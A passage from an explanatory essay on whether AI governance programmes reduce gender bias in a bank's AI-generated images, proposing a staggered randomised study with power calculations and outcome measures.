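Procedures can also protect a company without protecting anyone else. Deng and colleagues cite legal research showing that vague laws can encourage companies to create procedures, which courts then accept as evidence of care even when the companies' practices haven't changed. Edelman's work on US anti-discrimination law describes this pattern in personnel departments. A bank might similarly use a large number of bias assessments to persuade a regulator that it takes the problem seriously, while continuing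 to publish the same pictures.

Like a completed checklist, formal approval can also make people less curious. The product manager who trusted colleagues' approval might have looked more closely without an approval process.

The sceptics have the stronger case about programmes that mainly produce documents, because nothing in the research above shows that such programmes change what people see. Repeated public tests have better support, although the Gender Shades evidence covers three vendors and a different kind of software. The case for private audits that can block a launch is between these two. Such audits should work in principle, but only if managers use that power when a deadline is close.

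### A study the bank could run

The bank could test its own programme by introducing it to some teams before others. If 40 teams make its adverts and recruitment pages, the bank could draw lots to choose 20 to start in January and have the rest start in July. It could then compare the pictures the two groups publish between January and June. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the most committed teams all end up in one group.

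Both groups have the same two image systems and prompt template from the start. If only the programme teams had the template, the bank couldn't tell whether the template or the governance had caused any difference between the groups. The programme teams also get the checklist, the audit results, the two-stage review and an owner who can stop them using a system that fails. The other teams continue as before, although everyone must follow the law and withdraw demeaning pictures.

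The main outcome is the share of women among managers in published pictures. The bank collects the pictures from its website and live adverts itself, because teams might leave some out. It mixes them together so that labellers don't know which team made each picture. It also labels pictures from the previous six months, to check that the groups started out similar and to make the comparison more precise.

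If each team publishes about 40 pictures of managers in six months, each group will have 800. If the correlation between pictures from the same team is 0.05, those 800 give as much information as about 271 independent pictures. If women make up 30% of the managers pictured in the comparison group, the bank would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 42%. To detect a much smaller effect reliably, it would need more teams, which it could perhaps get by running the study with other banks.

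The bank should also report the result weighted by views, since that is closer to what the public sees. This figure will be less precise because a few large campaigns could dominate it. The bank also labels a random sample of all the pictures the systems produced for each group, including those staff did not choose, to find out where any change came from.

| Programme teams' pictures before staff selection | Programme teams' published pictures | Most likely explanation |
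|---|---|---|
| More balanced | More balanced | The programme changed how teams used the systems, and the improvement reached the public |
| More balanced | No clear difference | Staff choices cancelled out the improvement |
| No clear difference | More balanced | Review or selection made the difference |
| No clear difference | No clear difference | The programme had no effect, or one too small for the study to detect |

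The programme teams could complete every checklist item in all four cases, so the bank should use completion rates only to check whether the teams followed the programme, not as part of the main result.

Teams could also improve the figure in ways the bank didn't intend, for example by publishing fewer pictures of managers. The bank should count those pictures, compare their quality, and check whether the women and men differ in age or pose. It should also record the hours the programme takes, since a small improvement might not justify many hours of work.

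The study could underestimate the programme's effect if staff in the comparison teams hear about it and change their habits. Assigning whole offices instead of teams would reduce this problem, but would leave fewer units to compare. The bank should choose the main measure in advance and commit to publishing the result. Ideally, an outside researcher would hold the labels and do the analysis, because the people who run the programme will want it to succeed.

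A company with only one or two teams can't run this experiment, but it can separate the effect of the vendor's changes from the effect of its own. Suppose women made up 20% of the managers its image system drew last year. The company runs last year's prompts through this year's system and gets 35%, then runs this year's prompts and gets 40%. Apart from sampling error, the vendor's changes account for 15 points and the new prompts for 5. The company can't be sure that its programme produced those 5 points, because staff may have changed their prompts for other reasons.
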